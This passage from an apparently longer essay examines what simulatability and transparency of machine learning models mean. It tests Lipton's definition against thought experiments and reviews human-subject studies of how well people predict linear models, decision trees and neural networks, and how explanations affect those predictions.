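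Søgaard's argument is more about the size of the model than the length of a calculation. Someone who has followed one path through the million-question tree can completely explain its output for that house by citing 20 answers, but she still doesn't know what the tree does with most other houses.

Räz accepts Lipton's qualifications but thinks they apply to models of every kind. He also finds a difference between trees and linear models that counting steps does not capture. A tree that may grow without limit can match any finite set of data perfectly, so knowing only that a model is a tree gives almost no information about its behaviour, whereas a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, however many inputs it has. Lipton is right that people cannot always do the calculation for a model of either kind, but knowing that a very wide model is linear is still informative about how it behaves.

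### What "reasonable" leaves open

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. Suppose one reader allows a minute for a calculation and another allows a week. At one step a second, the strict reader accepts linear models with up to 30 inputs, and the generous one accepts up to about 300,000. They will disagree about many models that banks and hospitals might use, but both will reject a network with a billion weights, which is more than 3,000 times larger than the generous limit allows.

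The definition leaves open how much error to allow, as well as how much time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) adds a reasonable margin of error, and notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while this paper counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. A person whose estimates are always slightly off would do well on the first measure but could do badly on the second if the choices were close together. Errors also build up over long calculations. Someone who makes one slip in every 10,000 steps would make two when working through the wide linear model and about 200,000 when computing a single token of the large network.

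The definition also has to specify which aids are allowed. Pencil and paper seem harmless, and a calculator only saves time, but a person with a computer could "simulate" every model by running it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore require that a human alone does the simulating. The definition also has to specify which inputs the person must be able to handle. An unbalanced tree might reach a prediction for most houses in three questions and need 200 for the rest, and it is unclear from Lipton's wording whether a person who can handle only the common cases can simulate the tree.

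### The clerk who follows instructions

Suppose the estate agency gives a clerk the bent formula as a list of instructions. He subtracts 120 from the first number, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, multiplies by 500, and so on for eight steps. Nobody tells him that the numbers are areas and bathroom counts, or that the result is a price, but he gets the right answer every time.

A person can step through a model by hand without understanding it as a whole. Someone who understands the whole model can say something general about how its output depends on its inputs. A clerk who carries out every calculation in reasonable time may be unable to do this, because his work never requires him to look beyond the current line.

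The case is modelled on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules for matching one batch with another. By following the rules, he produces answers that pass for those of a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the conclusion that a person would not come to understand Chinese just by going through the steps of such a program. Searle was arguing against the idea that running a program is enough for a mind. His story also matters here because he understands each of the rules, which are in English, but could still fail to see what they accomplish together.

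Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) gives a good argument in the clerk's favour. He imagines a man who can't add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A booklet contains a table for pairs of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying, much as children learn to do at school. Levesque argues that if the man memorises the booklet, he has really learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't realise he is doing it. By the same reasoning, a clerk who has memorised his eight steps knows how to price houses the agency's way.

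The clerk knows how to carry out the steps, but that is not enough to understand the model. Levesque's man may not know that the order of the numbers makes no difference to the sum, and the clerk may not know that the estimates rise more slowly above 120 square metres. A defender of simulatability can object that the clerk never contemplates the entire model, as Lipton's stricter wording requires. The model has only eight steps, so he easily could, and he would probably then notice the change at 120 square metres. This reply works for small models, but it relies on contemplation rather than on the ability to carry out the steps, and "contemplation" is hardly clearer than "understanding", the word it was meant to explain.

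Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that every simulatable model is decomposable. The clerk also gives reason to doubt this, because he can run the formula without knowing what any of its inputs or parameters mean.

### The table with a million rows

Now suppose the agency prints its model as a table with a million rows, one for each combination of area (up to 1,000 square metres, in steps of 0.01) and number of bathrooms (one to ten). If the rows are sorted, a person can find the row for any house by opening the table in the middle, deciding which half contains it, and repeating this with that half. This takes at most twenty comparisons, as in the balanced tree.

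A person can get any output from the table in well under a minute without noticing any relation between the rows, so a short calculation is not enough for understanding the whole model. The table and the formula give the same predictions for these inputs, and both are quick to use. An attentive reader of the formula will find the bend, but someone who looks up one house at a time in the table may never notice it.

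One defence is to require that the model also be small. The table fails Lipton's strict test because nobody can contemplate a million rows. This defence is fair, and it means that the length of a calculation is not enough by itself to test understanding.

Levesque offers a different defence, arguing that large lookup tables exist only in philosophers' thought experiments. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that a sufficiently large table could carry on any conversation of limited length. Levesque calculates that a table for his lists of twenty numbers would already need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Storing only some of the answers wouldn't help, since a randomly chosen list would almost certainly be missing. So anyone who reliably gets these sums right must be working them out. Language models also have far too many possible inputs to list, so the same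 argument applies to them. But a table with a million rows can easily exist, as can a tree with a million questions, so the counterexample still applies to models of modest size.

In his view, the man with the booklet differs from a man with a table because the booklet would need perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, and the table can't be extended in this way. The amount of looking up doesn't matter. He thinks a procedure that fetched the sums of ten-digit pairs from an enormous store would still count as adding if it then combined them correctly. The same difference applies to the house model. A person with the formula can work out the estimate for 1,200 square metres or see what would change if the bend moved to 150. The table has no row for a house of that size, and moving the bend would mean reprinting most of it.

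*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a stricter test that excludes the table. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours and then has to operate it with a pen and blank paper. This "theory simulatability" rules out any model usable only by memorising a vast list of numbers. Commenters objected that large decision trees also fail the test, and the author agreed. They also objected that someone with the training data could, given enough time, retrain the network on paper. The author replied that this would make the training procedure transparent, but not the model. The clerk is still a problem for this test, because eight instructions are easy to memorise.

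### The expert who doesn't calculate

Computing one output of a linear model with ten million inputs by hand takes 20 million steps, or more than seven months at one step a second. A statistician who knows that the model is linear can still predict, without doing this calculation, that doubling a change in one input doubles its effect, that a given change has the same effect in every case, and that no input changes the effect of another.

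The argument that understanding doesn't require simulatability rests on three claims: she can foresee these consequences correctly for every input, she can't step through the model in any reasonable time, and foreseeing consequences without calculation is a form of understanding, as de Regt and Dieks proposed. If all three are true, people can understand a model that they can't simulate. Monte Carlo tree search supports the same conclusion, because a programmer can know exactly how it chooses a move without being able to carry out the search by hand.

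Lipton's defenders can reply that the statistician understands a good deal but doesn't "fully" understand the model, because she can't say what the output will be. But this makes full understanding depend on speed and stamina. A colleague who could calculate a thousand times faster would finish in under six hours, and it would be strange to say that he understood the model better for that reason alone.

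The defender's argument is stronger for experts whose foresight comes from experience, like the translator who has learned where a language model tends to go wrong. Her expectations are not guaranteed to hold for an unusual text, whereas stepping through the calculation, if she could do it, would still give the right prediction. The statistician's general predictions are guaranteed because they follow from the form of the model. Her case therefore shows that stepping through is unnecessary when a model has a simple form that people know, which large neural networks do not have.

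### Stepping through or just predicting

A defender can also drop the calculations and define simulating as predicting a model's outputs by any means, as much of the research now does. The forum post *how transparency changed over time* describes a simulatable model as one whose decisions a person can reproduce in their head *and* whose behaviour they can predict, as though these always went together. *Proto-lm* (2023) defines simulatability as a human's capacity to replicate a model's decision-making process, but measures the percentage of outputs that people replicate. *ConSim* (2025) leaves the process out of its definition. In its test, a person or a language model reads a description of the task, sees examples with the studied model's outputs, and guesses its outputs for new examples. The score is the share of correct guesses.

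Under this weaker reading, the expert qualifies, at least for the outputs she can foresee. The clerk and the user of the table also qualify, since both can produce every output, but so do people who know nothing about the model. If a classifier correctly names the animal in 98% of photographs, anyone who recognises animals can predict 98% of its outputs by naming the animal correctly. Only the remaining 2% would test whether they know anything about the classifier itself, and those cases matter most to someone deciding how far to rely on it.

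Researchers can correct for this by measuring an improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this definition:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The subtraction removes the credit for knowing the right answers, but the result measures how much the explanations help, not how well anyone understands the model. A person who already knew the house formula by heart would predict every price with or without an explanation, and would score zero. In this version of the test, a second neural network with the same architecture as the original makes the predictions instead of a person, on the grounds that such scores correlate with people's judgments of how useful explanations are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations, in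 which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation conveyed anything.

That paper also takes up Hase and Bansal's distinction between forward simulation, which is predicting the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, which is predicting the new output when someone changes an input whose output is already known. The counterfactual test is harder to pass with general knowledge alone if the changes are well chosen. Suppose a seller knows that the model's estimate is 300,000 euros for a house of 110 square metres with two bathrooms, and has to predict the estimate for the same house with 150 square metres. Knowing the property market might get her close, but to arrive at 365,000 euros she needs to know about the bend or follow the instructions as the clerk does.

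## Experiments on how well people comprehend a model they are shown

Researchers have shown models to several thousand people and asked them to predict the models' outputs. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and many of the models were hardly bigger than the house formula.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results afterwards. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Some of them had the help of this linear model, in dollars:

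price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The model predicts a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. Participants saw $1.0 million because the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000.

Some participants worked with a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area of an apartment. Others worked with a model that also used the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and the rounded predictions agreed for all but one of the test apartments. They showed each model either with its coefficients or as a black box, which made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. All participants saw all eight facts about every apartment.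 Where the predictions agreed, any difference between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

After ten practice apartments, the participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The simulation error is the difference between their guess and the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients clearly had the smallest error. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients had the largest, and did worse than people who saw no coefficients.

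That last result is odd because these people could see the complete formula. They could have reduced their error to almost nothing with eight multiplications and some addition, but they were paid a flat $2.50 and presumably didn't bother. People with a black box had only watched its predictions and developed a feel for them, yet they predicted its output more accurately. Both visible models are simulatable by Lipton's definition, since a person can do eight multiplications in a reasonable time, but this was a poor guide to whether people knew what the models would predict.

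People who saw the two-feature formula seem to have absorbed it. In a pilot for a later experiment, their price estimates for new apartments were close to the model's predictions before they saw those predictions. The researchers suspect that they were reusing the amounts per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments. Nobody had asked them to simulate the model, so this looks more like understanding than following instructions.

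But it didn't help them use the model. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. People who saw the simple formula departed from the predictions as much as people with the eight-feature black box.

### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the two-feature formula prices it at 1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at 1,516,000 dollars, of which 700,000 is for the two extra bathrooms.

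People who saw the model's coefficients could see that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, which was enough information to spot the mistake. Yet they corrected the price of the invented apartment less than people who did not see the coefficients. For the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

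A second experiment, with 750 people, repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the participants. The results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than those who didn't at correcting the model's mistakes.

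Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd. In the first two experiments, people also gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still in view, which may have pulled the estimate towards that guess. People who knew the simple formula could guess its high prediction fairly well, while people with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. This wrong assumption may have helped them estimate the price more accurately.

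The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the model's mistakes less, so their own guesses can't fully explain the effect. Half of the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and seeing the coefficients then made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people, although such a blunt warning might have outweighed almost any other influence.

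To catch a model's mistake, a person has to know what the model does, know roughly what the right answer would be, and notice that the case calls for comparing the two. Coefficients help only with the first of these, though they can help a good deal. The researchers found the weak spot by reading the coefficients, and remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

### Working out an output and foreseeing a change

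A person who can work through a model line by line may not be able to say what would happen to its output if an input changed. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same people could do both. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried.

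Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as the house formula does, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Here, 0.5 or more meant "yes". The inputs were numbers from made-up data, labelled a, b and so on, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

The participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and sum. After working out one output, they had to give the output for a slightly different input, for example with a = −89 instead of −85. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes altered the output, so someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question and 25% of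 the time on both.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People's 54% accuracy on changed inputs to the network is statistically no better than guessing. This seems to confirm the worry about the clerk. Of the 556 people who got the network's original output right, 337 (61%) also got the output for the changed input right, compared with 83% for the tree.

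But a correct "yes" can be a lucky guess. If everyone either calculated correctly or guessed, the 374 people who got the original output wrong were guessing, and about as many others guessed right, which leaves 182 who calculated it. About 187 of the 748 guessers would have got both questions right. Subtracting these from the 337 people who did leaves 150. On this assumption, 150 of the 182 people who calculated the output, or 82%, could also say what a small change would do. The assumption is too simple, because people who try to calculate also make mistakes, but the results are compatible with either view of the clerk. A test that asked for numbers instead of "yes" or "no" would distinguish between these views much better.

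The tree also had an advantage in presentation, since participants could simply follow the diagram again for the changed input.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each output. In one of their trees, reaching an answer five questions deep takes 17 operations, and ten questions deep takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network, so one step a second is a generous estimate of human speed. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The networks all needed more operations than the regressions, so the study doesn't establish whether people found them harder because they were networks or because they needed more operations. To test Lipton's view that size matters more than the family of model, researchers would have to compare trees and networks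 that need the same number of operations.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can grow in several ways, some of which may make it harder to use than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared some of these ways using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a learning program might produce. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants couldn't draw on what they knew about people. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day, should get either spices or both vegetables and grains.

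The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed answers from only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules. Participants answered three kinds of question: what to recommend to an alien, whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

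Newly defined terms slowed people down the most. Each additional term that the rules defined and then used added about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer, whereas each additional line added about 1 second. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers spelled out a recurring condition each time than when they gave it a name.

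This finding is some evidence against the expectation that a model becomes easier to understand once its recurring parts have names. But every question was about a different alien with its own rules, so people had little chance to get used to a name before they had to learn another. An engineer who works with the same model for months might well find the names worth learning.

Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than questions about what to recommend, depending on the experiment, and made more mistakes. Otherwise accuracy hardly varied, and added complexity did not significantly affect it. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so they believe the difficulty showed up as slower answers. A time limit would probably have led to more errors instead.

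### Isolating the effect of an explanation

With larger networks, researchers often show people explanations of individual outputs, hoping they will work out how the model behaves in general. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether this happens, using two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

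In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Both tests measured how much the predictions improved from the first round to the second.

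Hase and Bansal took four precautions, and claim to be the first to combine them. They didn't show people explanations for the inputs they were tested on, because some explanations reveal the output. They measured how well people predicted outputs without explanations. They made people answer every question, so that an explanation that applies to only a few inputs would not look better than it was. And they chose test inputs so that the network was right on half and wrong on half, which meant that people who simply gave the true answer would match the network's output only half the time.

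Without explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. The researchers then tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, raised the score for incomes by 11 percentage points but barely changed the score for reviews. A "prototype" explanation, which shows the most similar example from a stored set, raised scores on the counterfactual test by nearly 10 points. The researchers found no clear benefit from rules that give a sufficient condition for the output, step-by-step edits that lead to a different output, or a combination of all these methods.

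Even the two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, some of which group the same answers in different ways, and by the usual standard about one in twenty comparisons would look significant by chance even if the explanations had no effect. The margins of error were also wide, often around plus or minus 10 points, so the study could have missed real benefits. The second round repeated the first round's questions, so practice could also have raised scores and made the explanations look better than they were, yet most still showed no clear effect.

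One example from the study shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. According to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make this output very likely. People then had to predict the network's output for an edited version, which began "A teary film" and had other changes. The network classified it as negative. The explanation did not cover what the network does when "bittersweet" is missing. After reading explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 people predicted the output correctly.

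### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal also asked people how well each explanation showed them why the network had given its output. These ratings did not predict people's accuracy. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. People rated the combined explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve accuracy.

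Psychologists have found a similar gap with everyday objects. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand things such as zips and can openers. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items on a scale from 1 to 7, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

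Rozenblit and Keil proposed four reasons why people overestimate how well they understand how things work. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they can see. They mistake being able to name a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work. They don't notice that their explanations are incomplete, because it is unclear what a complete one would contain. They also rarely practise giving explanations. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, so a person who knows the buttons may feel that they know how the device works. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe that they know whatever they could easily look up.

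Most of these causes could apply to trained models. Someone who knows that a bank's model uses income and credit history may feel they know how it combines them. Experts may have the same illusion, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists could have it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested how well people without technical training understood a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. The model used seven facts about a borrower to predict the risk that they would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications in which colours showed how far each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk from a base of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also bring up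 new applications, or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

Participants explored a table with explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves overall, predicted its output for new applications, and finally saw how many predictions they had got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a moderator present and 107 did it alone online. The online group also began with a table without explanations.

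| Average rating after ... | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing outputs without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, people with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they felt they had. By the end, the online group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanation.

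The evidence for the illusion is better in the moderated group. In the original experiments, people lost confidence through trying to explain, and 48% of the moderated participants lowered their rating after trying to explain. Most of the online participants kept theirs until they saw their results, and anyone might lose some confidence after doing badly on a hard test. This test was hard because six of the questions asked people to place the predicted risk in one of five ranges. But a rating of 4 only meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the individual facts. A person could be right about that and still miss most of the ranges, so some of the ratings may have been less inflated than the test scores suggest.

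Chromik and colleagues also asked six of the moderated participants to think aloud. The participants looked for rules that always held. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, but then he found an applicant who didn't fit. All six realised that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They had trouble deciding whether an exception should change their general view. The colours were accurate for each applicant but didn't show how typical that applicant was.

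### Professionals and their tools

Professionals have trouble too, so lack of training may not fully explain these results. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, published in 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about how they use interpretability tools to uncover common problems in data and models. One tool was SHAP, the software behind the coloured loan table. The other builds generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at each curve individually. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even data scientists and engineers took the tools' graphics at face value and failed to use them effectively to find the problems.

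The 2020 study mainly examined how people use such tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners that compared people who had interpretability tools with people who did not. Those with tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

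If they are right, these practitioners stopped looking too early, when a clear display seemed to answer their question. The people pricing apartments apparently had a different problem, which was too many numbers to attend to. A tidier display may reduce that overload but also make it easier to stop too early.

### What a simulation score measures

A simulation score measures only how well people predict a model's outputs, and people can learn something real about the model without getting better at that. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* with 173 crowd workers and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model that gives each word a weight, and the other was BERT, an early transformer. People judge such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, so the workers couldn't predict the models' outputs well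 by guessing the true answer.

For each review, participants first predicted the model's output, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the model's output after each edit, and during the 90-minute study they saw its outputs for about 225 different texts on average. Some groups also saw explanations during the training phase.

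None of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions. For the linear model, people predicted 53% of the outputs without explanations and 55% when they had seen the words' weights in the training phase. Explanations did help one group edit reviews to change BERT's output. This group had seen highlighted words and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class, which the researchers took from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the test phase, without the list, the group changed BERT's output for 32% of the reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations. Explanations from LIME gave no such advantage.

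These people had learned which way certain words push BERT's output across many reviews, but apparently could not add up the effects of all the words in a review. Knowing the direction of these effects is a form of understanding by de Regt and Dieks's standard, but the simulation score did not measure it. Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should also measure editing.

A simulation score can also overstate how well someone understands a model. Suppose a test of the bent house formula uses ten houses, and only one is larger than 120 square metres. Someone who thinks the model uses the straight-line formula gets nine right and appears to understand the model almost completely. Test inputs chosen at random will mostly be ordinary, so if people's errors are concentrated on unusual inputs, those errors will barely lower the score. In the apartment experiments, the model's presentation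 affected people's corrections only because the researchers had deliberately added apartments with too many bathrooms.

Most of these participants were also new to the model and had little time. The online group in the loan study explored the explanations for less than four minutes on average. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at their 16 examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. One participant who thought aloud in the loan study expected to understand the model much better on a second attempt. Low scores under these conditions do not show what a developer could learn about the same model in a year, which would be expensive to test.

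More time would help with models of this size. Five of the seven facts in the loan model can take two values each, one can take three and one can take four, so there are at most 384 different applicants (2⁵ × 3 × 4). The complete predictor function would fit on a few sheets of paper, but the participants predicted only about a third of the outputs correctly.

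## Knowing a model's parts or how it was trained

The participants in the loan study did poorly even though they knew what each of the seven facts about a borrower meant. Knowing what goes into a model is evidently different from being able to predict its output. Lipton lists two kinds of transparency besides simulatability. A model has *decomposability* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. A learning procedure has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand how it behaves, for instance whether it always reaches the same solution.

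### Decomposability and the flu vaccine

In a decomposable decision tree, every question has a plain meaning, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is above 150. In a decomposable linear model, each weight represents the strength of the association between an input and the output. The inputs must also mean something. The models that Slack and colleagues tested aren't decomposable because their inputs were labelled a, b and so on, although many participants correctly worked out the models' outputs.

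Lipton warns that weights can seem intuitive and still be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

*Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* (Rojanaworarit, 2020) presents an example with 320 imaginary patients with a chronic lung disease. The table shows how many caught a flu-related respiratory infection.

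| Lung disease | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate | 6 of 40 (15%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Severe | 70 of 120 (58%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| All patients | 76 of 160 (47.5%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |

In a linear model whose only input is vaccination, that input has a weight of +0.08, so being vaccinated adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk. If severity is added as a second input, the weight for vaccination becomes −0.14 and the weight for severe disease is +0.42. The sign changes because doctors in this example mostly vaccinated the sickest patients, who catch more infections anyway. When severity is not an input, the vaccination weight also reflects the effect of severity.

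The same thing can happen with real data. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) reviewed 23 studies of flu vaccination. In a British study of elderly people, the odds of going to hospital with flu or pneumonia were 1.18 times as high for the vaccinated as for the unvaccinated. After the researchers adjusted for age, medical risk and repeat prescriptions, the figure was 0.79. Such a clear reversal was unusual, and in most of the studies adjustment only made the vaccine look somewhat more effective. But even adjusted figures can misstate the vaccine's effect. Nine of the 23 studies still found a significant effect outside the flu season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent.

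The weights still describe their own models accurately. Rojanaworarit's first model adds 8 points for each vaccinated patient, and the second subtracts 14. Readers who take either number as a fact about the vaccine fail to understand the world with the model.

The weights can also mislead people about the model, however. Someone who knows that the second model subtracts 14 points for vaccination might expect it to predict lower risks for the vaccinated patients than for the others. On average it predicts higher ones. Three quarters of the vaccinated patients have severe disease, compared with one quarter of the unvaccinated, so the average difference is

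−0.14 + 0.42 × (0.75 − 0.25) = +0.07

This person knows what every part of the model means but is still wrong about what it predicts for its actual patients. Those patients' predicted risks depend on which inputs occur together, and the model's parameters don't contain that information.

People can at least follow how the parts of a linear model determine its predictor function, because the model only adds them up. In other models, the function depends heavily on how the parts are arranged. Someone could know what every question in the million-question tree means, or what every unit in a large neural network does, without knowing how they work together.

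People can also understand a model that isn't decomposable. The estate agency's alternative program computes 5,000 × (10 + 0.4 × area + 3 × bathrooms). The 0.4 has no obvious meaning, but anyone who multiplies out the brackets knows how the program prices every house.

### Opacity to a particular person

The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and that it would be hard to see how anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes this remark when discussing why people cannot follow what large simulations do. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically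 opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

On this definition, the house formula is opaque to a customer now but may stop being opaque if the agency publishes it. Whether a network with a billion weights is essentially opaque to every human being depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, the network is essentially opaque, because nobody lives long enough to check them all. If a few hundred facts about the network's organisation would be enough, it may be opaque only until someone discovers them. Humphreys says that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers trivial, so his definition alone doesn't settle the question for neural networks. Alvarado (2021) disagrees with him about the source of opacity, arguing in *Explaining Epistemic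 Opacity* that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Humphreys describes many computations as too fast and too complex for anyone to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed isn't the problem, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can check it afterwards. She distinguishes three things a person can know about a program.

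*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. People often lack this knowledge of programs made by genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly mutates and recombines pieces of program and keeps the versions that do best at a task. The result can be so long and unintuitive that the person who set up the process can't say what rules it follows. Programs that people write can have the same problem. Climate scientists, for example, join many smaller models and add "kludges", local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. A tidy account of the algorithm then no longer quite matches the program.

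*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. They knew which function they wanted but had been mistaken about how the code computed it.

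*Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, making the result wrong even when the algorithm and the code are right.

Creel argues that none of these kinds of transparency guarantees another. For example, an engineer who can trace the response of every unit in a neural network knows in one sense how the code works, but she lacks functional transparency if she can't say why the network classifies a photograph correctly.

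Creel also objects to definitions that require a person to trace the steps from one input to one output. Someone might be able to follow only the path that leads straight to an error message, which would not make the whole program transparent. She instead requires knowledge of how the components relate to one another, which a reader of the million-question tree lacks. For deep networks, she doubts that a map of the components would be enough, because the units are so small, simple and numerous.

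A machine learning system contains two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Programmers have functional transparency about the first because they wrote it. Lipton's algorithmic transparency also concerns the first, but it requires more than knowing the rules, since a person can know exactly what a search procedure does at each step without knowing what solution it will reach.

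### What theorists know about training

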